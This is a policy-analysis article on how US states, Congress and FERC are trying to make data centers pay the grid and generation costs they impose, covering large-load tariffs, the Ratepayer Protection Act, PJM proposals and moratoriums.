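Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a sharp increase in active and proposed large-load tariffs since early 2025, according to *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026). The average size threshold for these tariffs has also risen, leaving more medium-sized data centers on ordinary rates. Klaus and MacCarthy count more than 300 data center bills in 30 state legislatures by 20 February 2026, including 18 that would require a separate rate class.

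Most tariffs cover only one utility, so a count of states overstates how widely customers are protected. Virginia's rule applies to Dominion and Ohio's applies to AEP Ohio, so a household served by another company in either state may have no such protection. The table compares states with different approaches.

| State | Who is covered | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Dominion customers of 25 MW or more with steady demand | 14 years; minimums of 85% for wires and 60% for generation | Takes effect January 2027 |
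| Ohio | New AEP Ohio data centers above 25 MW | Up to 12 years; minimum of up to 85% for wires | In force since 2025 |
| Indiana | Indiana Michigan Power customers of 70 MW or more at one site | 12 years after the build-up period; 80% minimum | Approved in 2025 |
| Oregon | Data centers above 20 MW served by investor-owned utilities | Separate class; contracts of at least 10 years | Law passed in 2025 |
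| Texas | Loads of 75 MW or more | Upfront connection costs; no separate tariff | Law passed in 2025 |
| New Jersey | New and existing data centers of 50 MW or more | Data center tariff | Legislature sent a bill to the governor in mid-2026 |
| California | Data centers | Tariff for transmission, distribution and generation costs | Legislature passed a bill in August 2026 |
| Georgia | Large commercial data centers | Ban on passing their costs to other customers | Bill failed in 2026 |
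| Pennsylvania | Data center developers | Full cost of new generation built for them | Governor's standards; legislation proposed |

New Jersey's bill stands out because it would cover existing data centers as well as new ones (Lutz, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers send data center tariff bill to governor*). It would therefore avoid a large exemption like Ohio's.

Georgia's failed bill would have gone further than a minimum payment. Klaus and MacCarthy write that it would have prohibited utilities from charging regular customers for the electricity costs of large commercial data centers and guarded against stranded investment. Such a law is harder to undo than a commission's rule because future commissioners would have to follow it. But the commission would still have needed to decide which shared costs belonged to data centers.

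Pennsylvania has concentrated on power plants, which Ohio's tariff leaves out. In June 2026, Governor Josh Shapiro announced the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards, which include environmental conditions and require developers to pay the full cost of new generation built to serve them. Shapiro wants the legislature to write the standards into law and make the state's tax exemption for data centers depend on meeting them. This comes closer to enforcing the pledge's first commitment than anything in Virginia or Ohio. But even if developers pay for every plant built to serve them, the region could still run short of power if too few plants are built.

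### Do these rates cover the cost of new equipment?

Travis Kavulla, a former chairman of Montana's utility commission who now works for the energy company Base Power, wrote the American Affairs essay on how data centers should pay for power. He thinks tariffs like Virginia's charge data centers too little, mainly because they are based on average costs and new equipment usually costs more than average.

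In the invented example, the average cost of generation was $15 per kilowatt-month. If Dominion had to build new plants at $25, serving 500 megawatts would cost $12.5 million a month for generation alone. The data center would pay only $7.5 million, even if it used all the capacity it had reserved. No minimum charge could recover the other $5 million, because even a 100 percent minimum would be billed at the $15 price.

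Ohio's tariff has the same limit, because it protects other customers only when a data center uses less power than it promised or leaves. A group of industrial customers that supported the tariff told the commission that data centers would pay the same rates as other large customers. A data center that forecast its demand accurately would pay no more than under the old tariff, which helped the group argue that the new one was fair.

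Kavulla also objects to the length of Virginia's contracts, because 60 percent of the charges for 14 years is much less than the cost of a power plant over its life. If Dominion recovered $1 billion evenly over 30 years, the guarantee would cover $280 million, before any profit or interest. That is the worst case, since a data center would pay more if it stayed past year 14 or used more than 60 percent.

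He also objects that although Virginia lets large customers buy power from a competing supplier, most new ones that do so will still owe Dominion the minimum charge for generation. If the data center in the example signed a contract for a new plant with another company, as the first commitment encourages, it would pay for that plant and also pay Dominion $4.5 million a month. The commission reasons that Dominion must plan and build for customers that could return to it later. The charge protects other ratepayers from the cost of stranded plants, but it penalizes a company for bringing its own power. A better rule might waive the charge for a customer that gave up the right to return.

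Despite these faults, Kavulla concedes that "something is better than nothing", though he would prefer auctions for grid capacity or payment in advance.

### Deals outside the standard rate

A tariff protects other customers less if the largest companies can negotiate special deals instead. Meta's agreement with Entergy in Louisiana and the confidential contract in Utah are both such deals, and outsiders can't check whether either customer covers its costs.

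Virginia's order concerns two Dominion rate schedules that let large customers, often data centers, pay a wholesale market-based price for generation instead of the standard rate. Suppose the standard price is 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the market price falls to 4. Customers on these schedules save 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, but Dominion still has to recover the fixed cost of its own plants from somebody.

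Dominion and the commission's staff agreed that costs could shift to other customers if the market price was below the standard rate and too many customers had signed up. Limiting participation reduces this risk because Dominion already has to buy some of its power from the market. The commission told Dominion to keep participation within the amount it has to buy and to report on it each year, but didn't set a cap. This protects other customers more than a confidential contract does, though it relies on Dominion to turn away large customers that want a lower price.

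### Is it fair to single out data centers?

Opponents of Ohio's tariff argue that it discriminates against one industry. State law bars utilities from charging customers different prices for the same service under substantially the same conditions, and the opponents said AEP Ohio had not shown any measurable difference between a data center and another customer of the same size. Sidecat complained that the utility's evidence included only a one-page summary of three demand scenarios.

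AEP Ohio replied that data centers were causing nearly all the growth and that their fortunes were linked. A car factory may be expanding when a steel mill closes, but many data centers could cut back at once if demand for AI fell. In a passage EPRI quotes, the commission agreed that data centers bring "industry-wide risks that are not present with other types of customers".

That is a good reason to ask data centers for more collateral, but a weaker one for exempting large factories altogether, because an unused substation costs the same whichever kind of customer it was built for. Virginia largely avoids this problem by defining its customer class by size and load factor, and Indiana's terms also apply to large customers in any industry.

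The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) warns that other heavy electricity users could face similar tariffs next. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, says the state should welcome large customers that can adjust their use. The paper also calls on the Ohio Supreme Court to reverse the data center tariff, which opponents have challenged there.

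The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also thinks AEP gains more from the tariff than its customers do. *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) points out that AEP told investors the contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. The association's expert witness had testified that the tariff could create several billion dollars in new costs for customers.

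Higher payments from data centers don't by themselves harm other customers and could lower their rates, depending on where the money goes. The settlement requires AEP Ohio to propose a way to return exit fees and forfeited collateral to its customers. The technology companies' version would also have credited customers with the revenue from minimum charges, which may have been better for households.

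### A model tariff for every state

Klaus and MacCarthy propose that the state commissions' association, NARUC, or an independent body write a standard large-load tariff. State commissions could use it as a guide when they divide costs between data centers and everyone else. Klaus and MacCarthy don't want to leave the matter to commissions alone, though. They also call on legislatures to pass laws that set the policy and direct commissions to carry it out. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says its authors' conclusions are their own.)

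A model would save smaller commissions a lot of work. Ohio's case took 14 months and produced two competing settlements, and few commissions could repeat that for every utility. Common terms would also make it harder for developers to play states against each other. A company that dislikes a 14-year contract can now look for a utility that offers a ten-year one. A model could also supply details that the pledge leaves out, such as the minimum payment and contract length.

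But the model would bind nobody until a commission or legislature adopted it, and a single version wouldn't suit every state. Virginia can set a minimum charge for generation because Dominion owns power plants, but Ohio can't do the same because its wires company owns none. The model would also have to specify how to divide the cost of shared lines and plants, a question Virginia's commission left to later cases even after a nine-day hearing and a full cost study. Utilities may resist some of the answers. Martucci (2026) reports in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that people involved in these cases see the way utilities make profits as one obstacle, along with public opposition and changing state policies.

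The Regulatory Assistance Project expects data center tariffs to help but says "broader structural change cannot be ignored". Even if a state commission made every data center pay for all the wires it needs, most households in PJM's restructured states would still pay more when the capacity price rose.

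## What would federal law and federal regulators require?

No federal law makes data centers pay for the costs they create. The bill that came closest to passing in 2026, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would only have required state commissions to consider a federal standard for charging data centers, which they could then reject. It passed the House almost unanimously but stalled in the Senate. FERC has stronger powers over transmission and wholesale markets, and it has demanded new rules for large loads, but by early December most of those rules were still proposals.

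### The standard in the Ratepayer Protection Act

U.S. Representatives Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced the *Ratepayer Protection Act* (H.R. 9340) on 18 June 2026. It would amend the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which lists standards for retail electricity service that states must consider.

The committee's version, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would add a standard requiring a data center's rate to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any generation, transmission or distribution upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data center ended its contract or stopped buying power. Before making an upgrade, the utility would also have to get financial assurances or a contribution from the data center to cover the cost.

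As written, the federal standard is tougher than the tariffs in Virginia and Ohio, which mostly charge average costs. It would charge the cost of the new equipment instead. For the 500-megawatt data center in the earlier example, that would raise the monthly charge for generation from at most $7.5 million to $12.5 million.

The standard's coverage is weaker. It applies only to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 megawatts at one site or campus, while Virginia's rule starts at 25 megawatts. It covers only customers that request or sign a contract after the law takes effect. A commission would still have to decide how much of a shared line was "necessary to serve" a data center. The standard also wouldn't compensate other customers when a data center's demand raised the wholesale price of power.

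### What does a duty to consider involve?

PURPA already sets out how a state considers a standard, and the bill would add its own deadlines:

1. Within a year of the law taking effect, the state commission opens a proceeding for each utility it regulates, or at least sets a hearing date. Larger cooperatives and city-owned utilities that set their own rates do the same for themselves.
2. The commission gives public notice and holds a hearing. The utility, its customers and the Department of Energy all have a right to take part.
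3. Within two years, the commission decides whether the standard is appropriate and explains its decision in writing, using the evidence from the hearing.
4. The commission adopts the standard or declines. If it declines, it publishes its reasons.

A commission can fully comply with the law by considering the standard and rejecting it. If it misses the deadline, it must consider the standard in a later rate case.

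The bill would exempt many utilities even from this requirement. A utility is exempt if its state has already adopted a comparable standard for it, held a proceeding to consider one, or voted on one in the legislature. Dominion in Virginia and AEP Ohio would probably qualify. The outcome of the proceeding or vote doesn't matter, so a utility could be exempt because its state considered a comparable standard and rejected it. The bill would have the most effect in states that haven't formally considered such a standard.

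PURPA's earlier standards have a mixed record, and it is hard to tell how much effect they had. The 1978 list included time-of-day rates, which charge more when demand is high, but most American households still pay a price that doesn't vary by the hour. In 2005 Congress added net metering, which credits customers for the surplus power from their solar panels. Most states adopted some form of it, but many had done so before 2005.

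Another part of PURPA is binding and requires utilities to buy power from certain small renewable plants and from factories that generate electricity along with heat. That requirement helped create an industry of independent power producers. The contrast supports the bill's critics, but a duty to consider would still give consumer advocates a hearing they didn't have to fight for, and commissioners who refused to charge data centers the full cost would have to explain why in public.

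### The votes in Congress

A House subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 24 June, as Argus' *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026) reported. The Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52 to 0 on 21 July, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on 16 September.

Senator Jon Husted of Ohio had introduced a companion bill, S. 5028, in July. The day after the House vote, he asked the Senate to pass the House bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, objected because the standard would be voluntary. He then asked for consent to pass his own mandatory bill, and Ohio's other senator, Republican Bernie Moreno, objected, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

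On 30 September a motion to take up the House bill failed in the Senate, where the 57 to 43 vote in favor was three short of the 60 needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names the four Democrats who voted for it: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

Majority Leader John Thune called the bill "common sense". He said that, given its support in the House, it was hard to see any reason to block it except to deny Republicans an election-year win. Husted told the Senate it was "the only path that we can take today" to lower electricity prices. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said, "They want it optional, which means zero. We want it mandatory," according to the Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026).

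Husted's claim was too strong. If the bill had become law in October 2026, states would have had until October 2028 to decide, and the standard would have applied only to new contracts. It might have prevented some future increases, but it wouldn't have lowered anyone's current electricity bill.

Thune had better grounds for suspicion. Nearly every House Democrat had voted for the bill two weeks earlier, when it was just as voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that Senate Democrats knew passage could help Husted win reelection. But Senate Democrats, unlike House Democrats, could hold out for a stronger law, because Republicans needed seven of them to reach 60 votes. The voluntary bill also wasn't the only option, since Heinrich had offered a mandatory alternative that Republicans blocked.

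Some opponents of data centers didn't want the bill at all. Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that wants a moratorium, calls it the "Ratepayer Deception Act" in *The “Ratepayer Protection” Act Won’t Protect Us from Data Centers* and argues that the bill would protect utilities' shareholders rather than their customers.

News organizations had reported no further vote by early December. The bill lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it. Congress could pass it before then as part of a deal on permits for energy projects. Thune said in September that the Senate's return to the ratepayer bill would depend partly on how quickly it got through other business, including such a deal. House Republicans have also drafted the POWER Act, which combines 19 energy bills, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package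 to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*.

Husted lost his seat in November, and Democrats will control both houses next year. They could then bring up a mandatory bill, but under the Senate's current rules they would need Republican votes to reach 60. They would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### Why the data center industry turned against the bill

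The original bill covered any customer with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. The Data Center Coalition supported that version, and Microsoft and Google endorsed it. Just before the July vote, committee leaders narrowed the bill to data centers. The coalition's president, Josh Levi, complained that the change would "single out the data center industry" and leave the public exposed to the costs of other industries' growth (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*). Neither Microsoft nor Google had publicly changed its position by then.

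The American Iron and Steel Institute and the Industrial Energy Consumers of America endorsed the change, which spared their members a possible new charge.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* makes the same objection as Levi and calls for a separate rate class for all customers that draw 100 megawatts or more.

They and Londoño, who made the same point about the pledge, are right that a factory of the same size needs similar equipment. But the narrower version is less of a problem than it seems, because states could still apply the standard to factories. Indiana's tariff already covers large customers in every industry. The objection would matter more for a mandatory federal law, which could prevent states from widening its rules.

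### Could Congress make the standard mandatory?

Congress could impose a binding requirement, but probably not by changing "consider" to "adopt" in the House bill, because the Constitution limits the federal government's power to give orders to the states.

Mississippi challenged PURPA soon after it passed, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *FERC v. Mississippi* in 1982. The justices split five to four on whether Congress could make states consider the standards. The majority reasoned that Congress could have taken over utility regulation entirely, because electricity is interstate commerce, so it could take the milder step of requiring states to consider the standards if they wanted to keep regulating. But in later cases, beginning with *New York v. United States* in 1992, the Court ruled that Congress can't order a state to enact or administer a federal program. A law that commanded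 state commissions to adopt a data center tariff would be open to challenge under those rulings.

A mandatory law would have a better chance if it regulated the utilities or the data centers directly, or gave the job to a federal agency. The Federal Power Act leaves retail rates to the states, but Congress can amend it. The obstacle is mostly political, because such a law would take power from state commissions that have regulated retail rates for over a century.

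The other bills before Congress take several of these routes.

| Proposal | Who would have to act | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State commissions | Consider charging new data centers of 100 MW or more the full added cost of serving them |
| Fair Allocation of Infrastructure Responsibility for Data Act | Probably state commissions | Consider barring certain utilities from recovering data center costs |
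| Heinrich's bill | FERC, then large customers | Pay for the grid upgrades they need |
| Byron Donalds's bill | Data centers | Get energy and water from independent sources |
| GRID Act (Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal) | Data centers | Get their power from outside the shared grid |

The U.S. House's *Fair Allocation of Infrastructure Responsibility for Data Act* (2026), introduced on 13 July, would create a PURPA standard prohibiting some utilities from recovering costs associated with data centers. This sounds much tougher than the PURPA standard in the House-passed bill, but it wouldn't necessarily be a stronger law. If it worked like the other PURPA standards, a state could consider the prohibition and turn it down.

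Heinrich's bill is the clearest alternative because it directs FERC to write rules requiring large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need. In return, companies that fund upgrades would receive reliable transmission service. The bill covers large customers in general, which would address the industry's complaint about being singled out.

Roll Call and the Associated Press, though, describe Heinrich's bill as concerning grid upgrades, while the House bill's standard also includes power plants. If that is right, Heinrich's mandatory bill would leave out the cost of power plants, which is often large and which the voluntary House bill covers. The reach of Heinrich's bill would also depend on whether it expanded FERC's authority. A rule that relied on FERC's existing powers over transmission would not cover most of Texas, where data centers are growing especially fast.

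The bills from Donalds, a Florida Republican, and from Hawley and Blumenthal would avoid having to divide shared costs by separating data centers from the shared system, a much bigger change than a new tariff. News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) reported after the House vote that critics of data centers wanted Congress to do more but had found no easy or obvious answer about what to do next.

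### What FERC ordered in June

FERC doesn't need a new law to change how grid operators treat large loads. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting customers of 20 megawatts or more. One of the 14 principles in his proposal was that large customers would pay 100 percent of the cost of the network upgrades they required. That would have made much of the pledge's second commitment enforceable.

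On 18 June, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it oversees instead of writing the rule. It argued that one rule wouldn't suit six regions with different markets and degrees of progress. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the orders fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

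The orders are "show cause" orders under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC investigate a tariff on its own initiative and replace it if it is unjust or unreasonable. FERC preliminarily found that each operator's tariff appeared to fail that test because it lacked adequate terms for large loads. The operators and the companies that own their transmission lines had 60 days to defend their tariffs or explain how they would fix them. They could also ask for a pause of up to 90 days to write their own proposals.

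Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* explains that the orders themselves did not change any tariff or impose a duty on any customer. The law firm also notes that FERC avoided claiming the broad authority over large customers' connections that Wright had suggested. FERC relied instead on its established power over transmission service, which is easier to defend in court but leaves more to the states.

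The most important item for household bills is the cost-recovery agreement, which FERC told four of the operators to address. A power plant that wants to connect can be required to pay for network upgrades before it opens, but a data center usually pays for them through its rates, only after service begins. That creates the risk of stranded costs. Under the agreement, the data center would commit in advance to paying an amount probably based on the megawatts of transmission service requested for it. Its payments would reduce what the line's owner collects from everyone else.

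Suppose transmission service costs $50,000 a year per megawatt, and a data center requests 500 megawatts but uses only 200. Without an agreement, it pays only for what it uses, or $10 million a year. With an agreement to pay for all 500 megawatts, it pays $25 million, and the extra $15 million reduces other customers' rates. But if the upgrades built for the data center cost $40 million a year, its payment is still $15 million short. Like Ohio's tariff, this kind of agreement would protect other customers if a data center's expected demand didn't materialize, but it wouldn't necessarily cover the full cost of upgrades that are more expensive than average, which Wright's 100 percent principle would have required.

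FERC also promised to protect "existing deals", so the new terms will apply mainly to future customers. The orders don't apply to areas without a regional grid operator, including much of the Southeast and the West. By FERC's count, the six regions contain nearly two-thirds of the demand served under rates it regulates.

### What the grid operators have proposed

The main filings arrived on 16 November, about when the 60 days would have ended for an operator that took the full 90-day pause. In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) calls the changes sweeping. PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. According to Howland, other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and more transparent costs.

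A joint review could reduce costs as well as delays. For example, a 500-megawatt data center and a 500-megawatt power plant might be due to connect near each other. An engineer who studies only the data center may conclude that it needs a new line to bring power in, and one who studies only the plant may conclude that it needs a new line to carry power out. An engineer who studies them together may find that neither line is needed.

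Interested parties have 30 days to respond to the filings, so FERC will not decide until after mid-December. If FERC finds the proposals inadequate, it can impose its own terms. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act, and called this "a statement of duty" rather than a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). FERC has also kept Wright's proposal open, so it could still write a national rule.

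### Faster connections for customers that bring their own supply

FERC has had more success offering data centers a quicker connection in return for easing the strain on the grid. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already has two such arrangements. One speeds up the review of a new power plant that will serve a large customer no more than two substations away. The other gives a large customer up to seven years of "non-firm" service, which the operator can interrupt when the lines are full.

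PJM is getting similar options for data centers that share a site with a power plant. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create three new kinds of transmission service, and it set their rates and terms in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report (2026). An interim service lets a data center connect before the network upgrades are finished if it accepts interruptions until then. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* says a large data center taking ordinary service would probably have to wait for all the upgrades.

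The other two are "contract demand" services, one firm and one non-firm. They let a data center reserve a fixed amount of grid power instead of enough for its whole site. A 500-megawatt data center with 400 megawatts of its own generation might reserve only 100. The utility then has less to build, but the data center has to cut its use if its own plant fails. FERC also found that PJM's existing rules for subtracting on-site generation from a customer's demand were unjust and unreasonable. Under rules like those, a customer can avoid paying for a grid it still relies on for backup.

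These services encourage companies to keep the pledge's first commitment, because a company that brings supply can open sooner. For a hyperscaler, opening a year earlier may be worth more than any saving on its power bill. But a company willing to wait can still connect without bringing supply.

### Can PJM require data centers to bring supply?

In November 2025, PJM's market monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM could make a large load wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve it. FERC denied the complaint, RTO Insider reports. PJM's board had chosen a milder package, with a fast track for new power plants, better demand forecasts, and a rule that large loads either bring capacity or accept being cut off first. That package and the later proposals have had mixed results at FERC.

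| PJM measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fast track for new power plants | FERC approved it in June |
| New services for data centers beside power plants | FERC set the terms in June and ordered further changes |
| Cutting off large loads that bring no new supply | FERC rejected most of it on 9 October |
| Backstop purchase of extra capacity | FERC partly approved it in September; PJM has revised the plan |
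| Joint review of large loads and power plants | PJM proposed it in November |

The October decision was the biggest setback for anyone hoping a federal regulator would enforce the first commitment. *FERC Denies Plan That Would Shield Energy Customers* (Douglas, 2026), from West Virginia's public broadcaster, reported that FERC had rejected a plan that would have shielded regular customers, who compete with data centers for the same power. FERC objected mainly to the plan's intrusion on state jurisdiction, so the decision leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026).

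States can act on this themselves. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator order power cuts to new large customers in an emergency. But the states in PJM share one pool of power plants. If Virginia required its data centers to bring their own supply and Ohio didn't, a shortage caused in Ohio could still raise prices in Virginia.

The fast track should help, though it is small. It allows up to ten projects a year for two years, each of at least 250 megawatts and able to start running within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). If developers filled all 20 places with gas plants of the minimum size, they would add 5,000 megawatts. At the 79 percent credit PJM gave its benchmark gas plant, that would count as 3,950 megawatts of capacity, compared with the 6,831-megawatt shortage in the July auction. Larger plants would add more.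 But a plant approved in 2026 that took the full three years would open in 2029, when the delivery year with the shortage would be over or nearly over.

### Who will pay for PJM's backstop purchase?

PJM had planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October for its backstop, the one-time purchase meant to fill the shortage. Just before the offer period began, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed the purchase. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). Ten days later FERC rejected the curtailment plan (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026).

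The dispute matters because the same purchase can cost households a lot or very little, depending on how PJM divides the bill. Suppose the backstop adds $200 million a year to the region's costs, and one utility has 20 percent of the region's demand but 90 percent of its new data centers. If PJM charges utilities by their total demand, this utility pays $40 million and the others pay $160 million for a shortage they mostly didn't cause. If PJM charges them by their data center growth, this utility pays $180 million and the others pay $20 million.

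Charging by growth is fairer, but regulators must decide whose forecast to use. A utility that expects to be billed for the data centers it predicts has a reason to predict fewer. Utilities have already lowered their forecasts, which may make them more accurate, because many announced projects will never open. But if utilities cut their forecasts too far, PJM will buy too little capacity, and everyone in the region will share the risk of a shortage.

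The revised plan also reduces the utilities' own financial risk, according to the consulting firm ICF, as Howland reported in November. Someone still has to bear the risk that a data center doesn't arrive after PJM has bought power for it. To address this, the Department of Energy asked PJM to track delayed and canceled projects and charge the customers responsible.

Even a fair division among utilities wouldn't determine what households pay, because each utility still has to divide its share among its own customers. In the example, the utility that owes $180 million could recover all of it from its data centers or spread it over every home and shop it serves. FERC can't make that choice, and a state could make it under the Ratepayer Protection Act only if its commission had chosen to adopt the standard.

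## Should construction be halted, or should data centers leave the shared system?

Tariffs and federal cost standards are based on the assumption that companies will keep building data centers and connecting them to the shared grid. Other proposals would stop construction or move data centers' power supply outside the utility's accounts. Some would keep data centers on the grid but require them to use less power when the grid is most strained. States could also attach conditions to their tax breaks and require companies to publish information they now keep secret.

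Data centers can raise other customers' bills through shared costs for plants and wires, discounts for data centers, stranded costs and higher wholesale prices. These proposals differ in how many of those four problems they would prevent.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who can enact it | Cost routes it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Developers of new or expanding data centers | Congress, states, local governments | All four for the projects it stops, none for data centers already running |
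| Competing suppliers | Data centers and the suppliers they choose | State legislatures | Shared and stranded costs of power plants |
| Off-grid power | Data centers that choose it, or all of them under some bills | State legislatures, Congress | All four, though gas may still cost more |
| Conditions on tax breaks | Companies that claim the tax break | State legislatures | Only those that the conditions cover |
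| Disclosure | Data centers, utilities and local officials | Congress, states, commissions | None directly, but it exposes discounts |
| Flexible demand | Large customers, usually new ones | States, commissions, and grid operators with FERC's approval | Much of the cost of meeting peak demand, including higher capacity prices |

### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a national halt on 25 March, three weeks after the companies signed the pledge. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including those already under construction. It would cover any facility that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any data center above 20 megawatts with the dense server racks or liquid cooling that AI computing tends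 to need.

The moratorium has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before their release, preventing AI from displacing workers and sharing the industry's wealth with the public. New data centers would need the consent of nearby communities, could not receive subsidies and could not raise anyone's electricity bill. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

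Even a perfect tariff in every state would not lift the halt, because electricity is only one of the sponsors' concerns. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes the legislation mainly as a pause in AI development. The legislation's condition on electricity bills would also be as hard to verify as the pledge's general promise to protect consumers.

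A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, because one Congress can't bind the next. Even so, the moratorium would give the companies a strong reason to accept terms they now oppose. Construction now continues unless 60 senators agree on a rule, whereas under the moratorium it would stay stopped until 60 senators agreed to restart it.

*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by PBS, described the bill as unlikely to advance when it was introduced. It has since gained supporters. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has endorsed a federal moratorium. On 17 November, members of Congress and two newly elected Democrats called for the bill's passage at an event hosted by Food & Water Watch, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems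 urge a national moratorium* (2026). But sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

### Why a tariff doesn't satisfy supporters of a halt

Food & Water Watch called for a halt to construction before Trump announced the pledge. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, says in *Trump’s Expected SOTU ‘Rate Payer Protection Pledge’ on Data Centers Is Nonsense* (2026) that the country should study data centers' effects before determining "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. The group had organized a December 2025 letter in which more than 230 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium.

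A tariff sets a price for electricity service. It doesn't determine whether a data center should be built, and it leaves water use, noise and pollution to other rules. Food & Water Watch estimates that cooling AI data centers could take 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. Jones also doesn't trust the companies or the Trump administration, and how well a tariff works depends on the regulators who apply it.

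A stronger argument about bills is that no tariff can make a power plant open sooner. PJM is already short of capacity, and developers can't build many gas plants before 2029. A halt across the region would stop new data centers from adding to the shortage while supply catches up. It wouldn't quickly lower bills, because PJM has already set capacity prices through May 2029.

A moratorium based on size would block data centers that are expensive to serve, but it would also block those that are cheap to serve and would save other customers money.

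### Maine's veto and New York's pause

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed LD 307, a statewide moratorium on data centers larger than 20 megawatts that would have lasted until November 2027. Mills said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a closed paper mill in the town of Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. The mill once provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base. The developers planned to reuse its buildings and electrical equipment, which Mills said would avoid harm to ratepayers.

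Melanie Sachs, who chairs the legislature's energy committee, replied that protecting one project could have serious consequences for all ratepayers (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*). An exemption for any site with enough spare grid capacity might have addressed both concerns. Lawmakers instead tried to override the veto, but the House voted 72 to 65 for the bill, well short of the required two-thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

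On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a pause, but it does not stop all data center construction. Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state's environmental agency from processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) explains that a project needing only local permits may still go ahead. The pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying data centers' environmental effects, and the order sets no deadline for that study.

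The legislature had passed a different version in June. Its bill would pause state permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). In early December the bill had not yet reached Hochul, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*.

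Neither version decides what data centers should pay. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* makes the general objection in its title, and a pause that ended without new rules would only delay the same costs. New York has at least given its utility regulators until 12 February 2027 to publish a plan for connecting large customers, and Hochul intends to seek legislation next year on who pays for infrastructure.

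Long and Webb (2026) report in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that lawmakers in 15 states have introduced moratorium bills. The proposed size limits include 1 megawatt in Virginia, 5 in South Carolina and 50 in South Dakota, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). New Hampshire's bill failed, and South Dakota chose to let local governments ban or regulate data centers. In Washington State, Governor Bob Ferguson backed tighter regulation in December, while environmental justice groups kept pushing for a moratorium (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

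Texas halted new data center connections to the grid pending an audit involving the state's grid operator, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).

### Do bans just move the projects?

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centers by October, according to ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Some have since extended their pauses, including Edmond, Oklahoma, which voted six days after the midterms to extend its pause until June 2027, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

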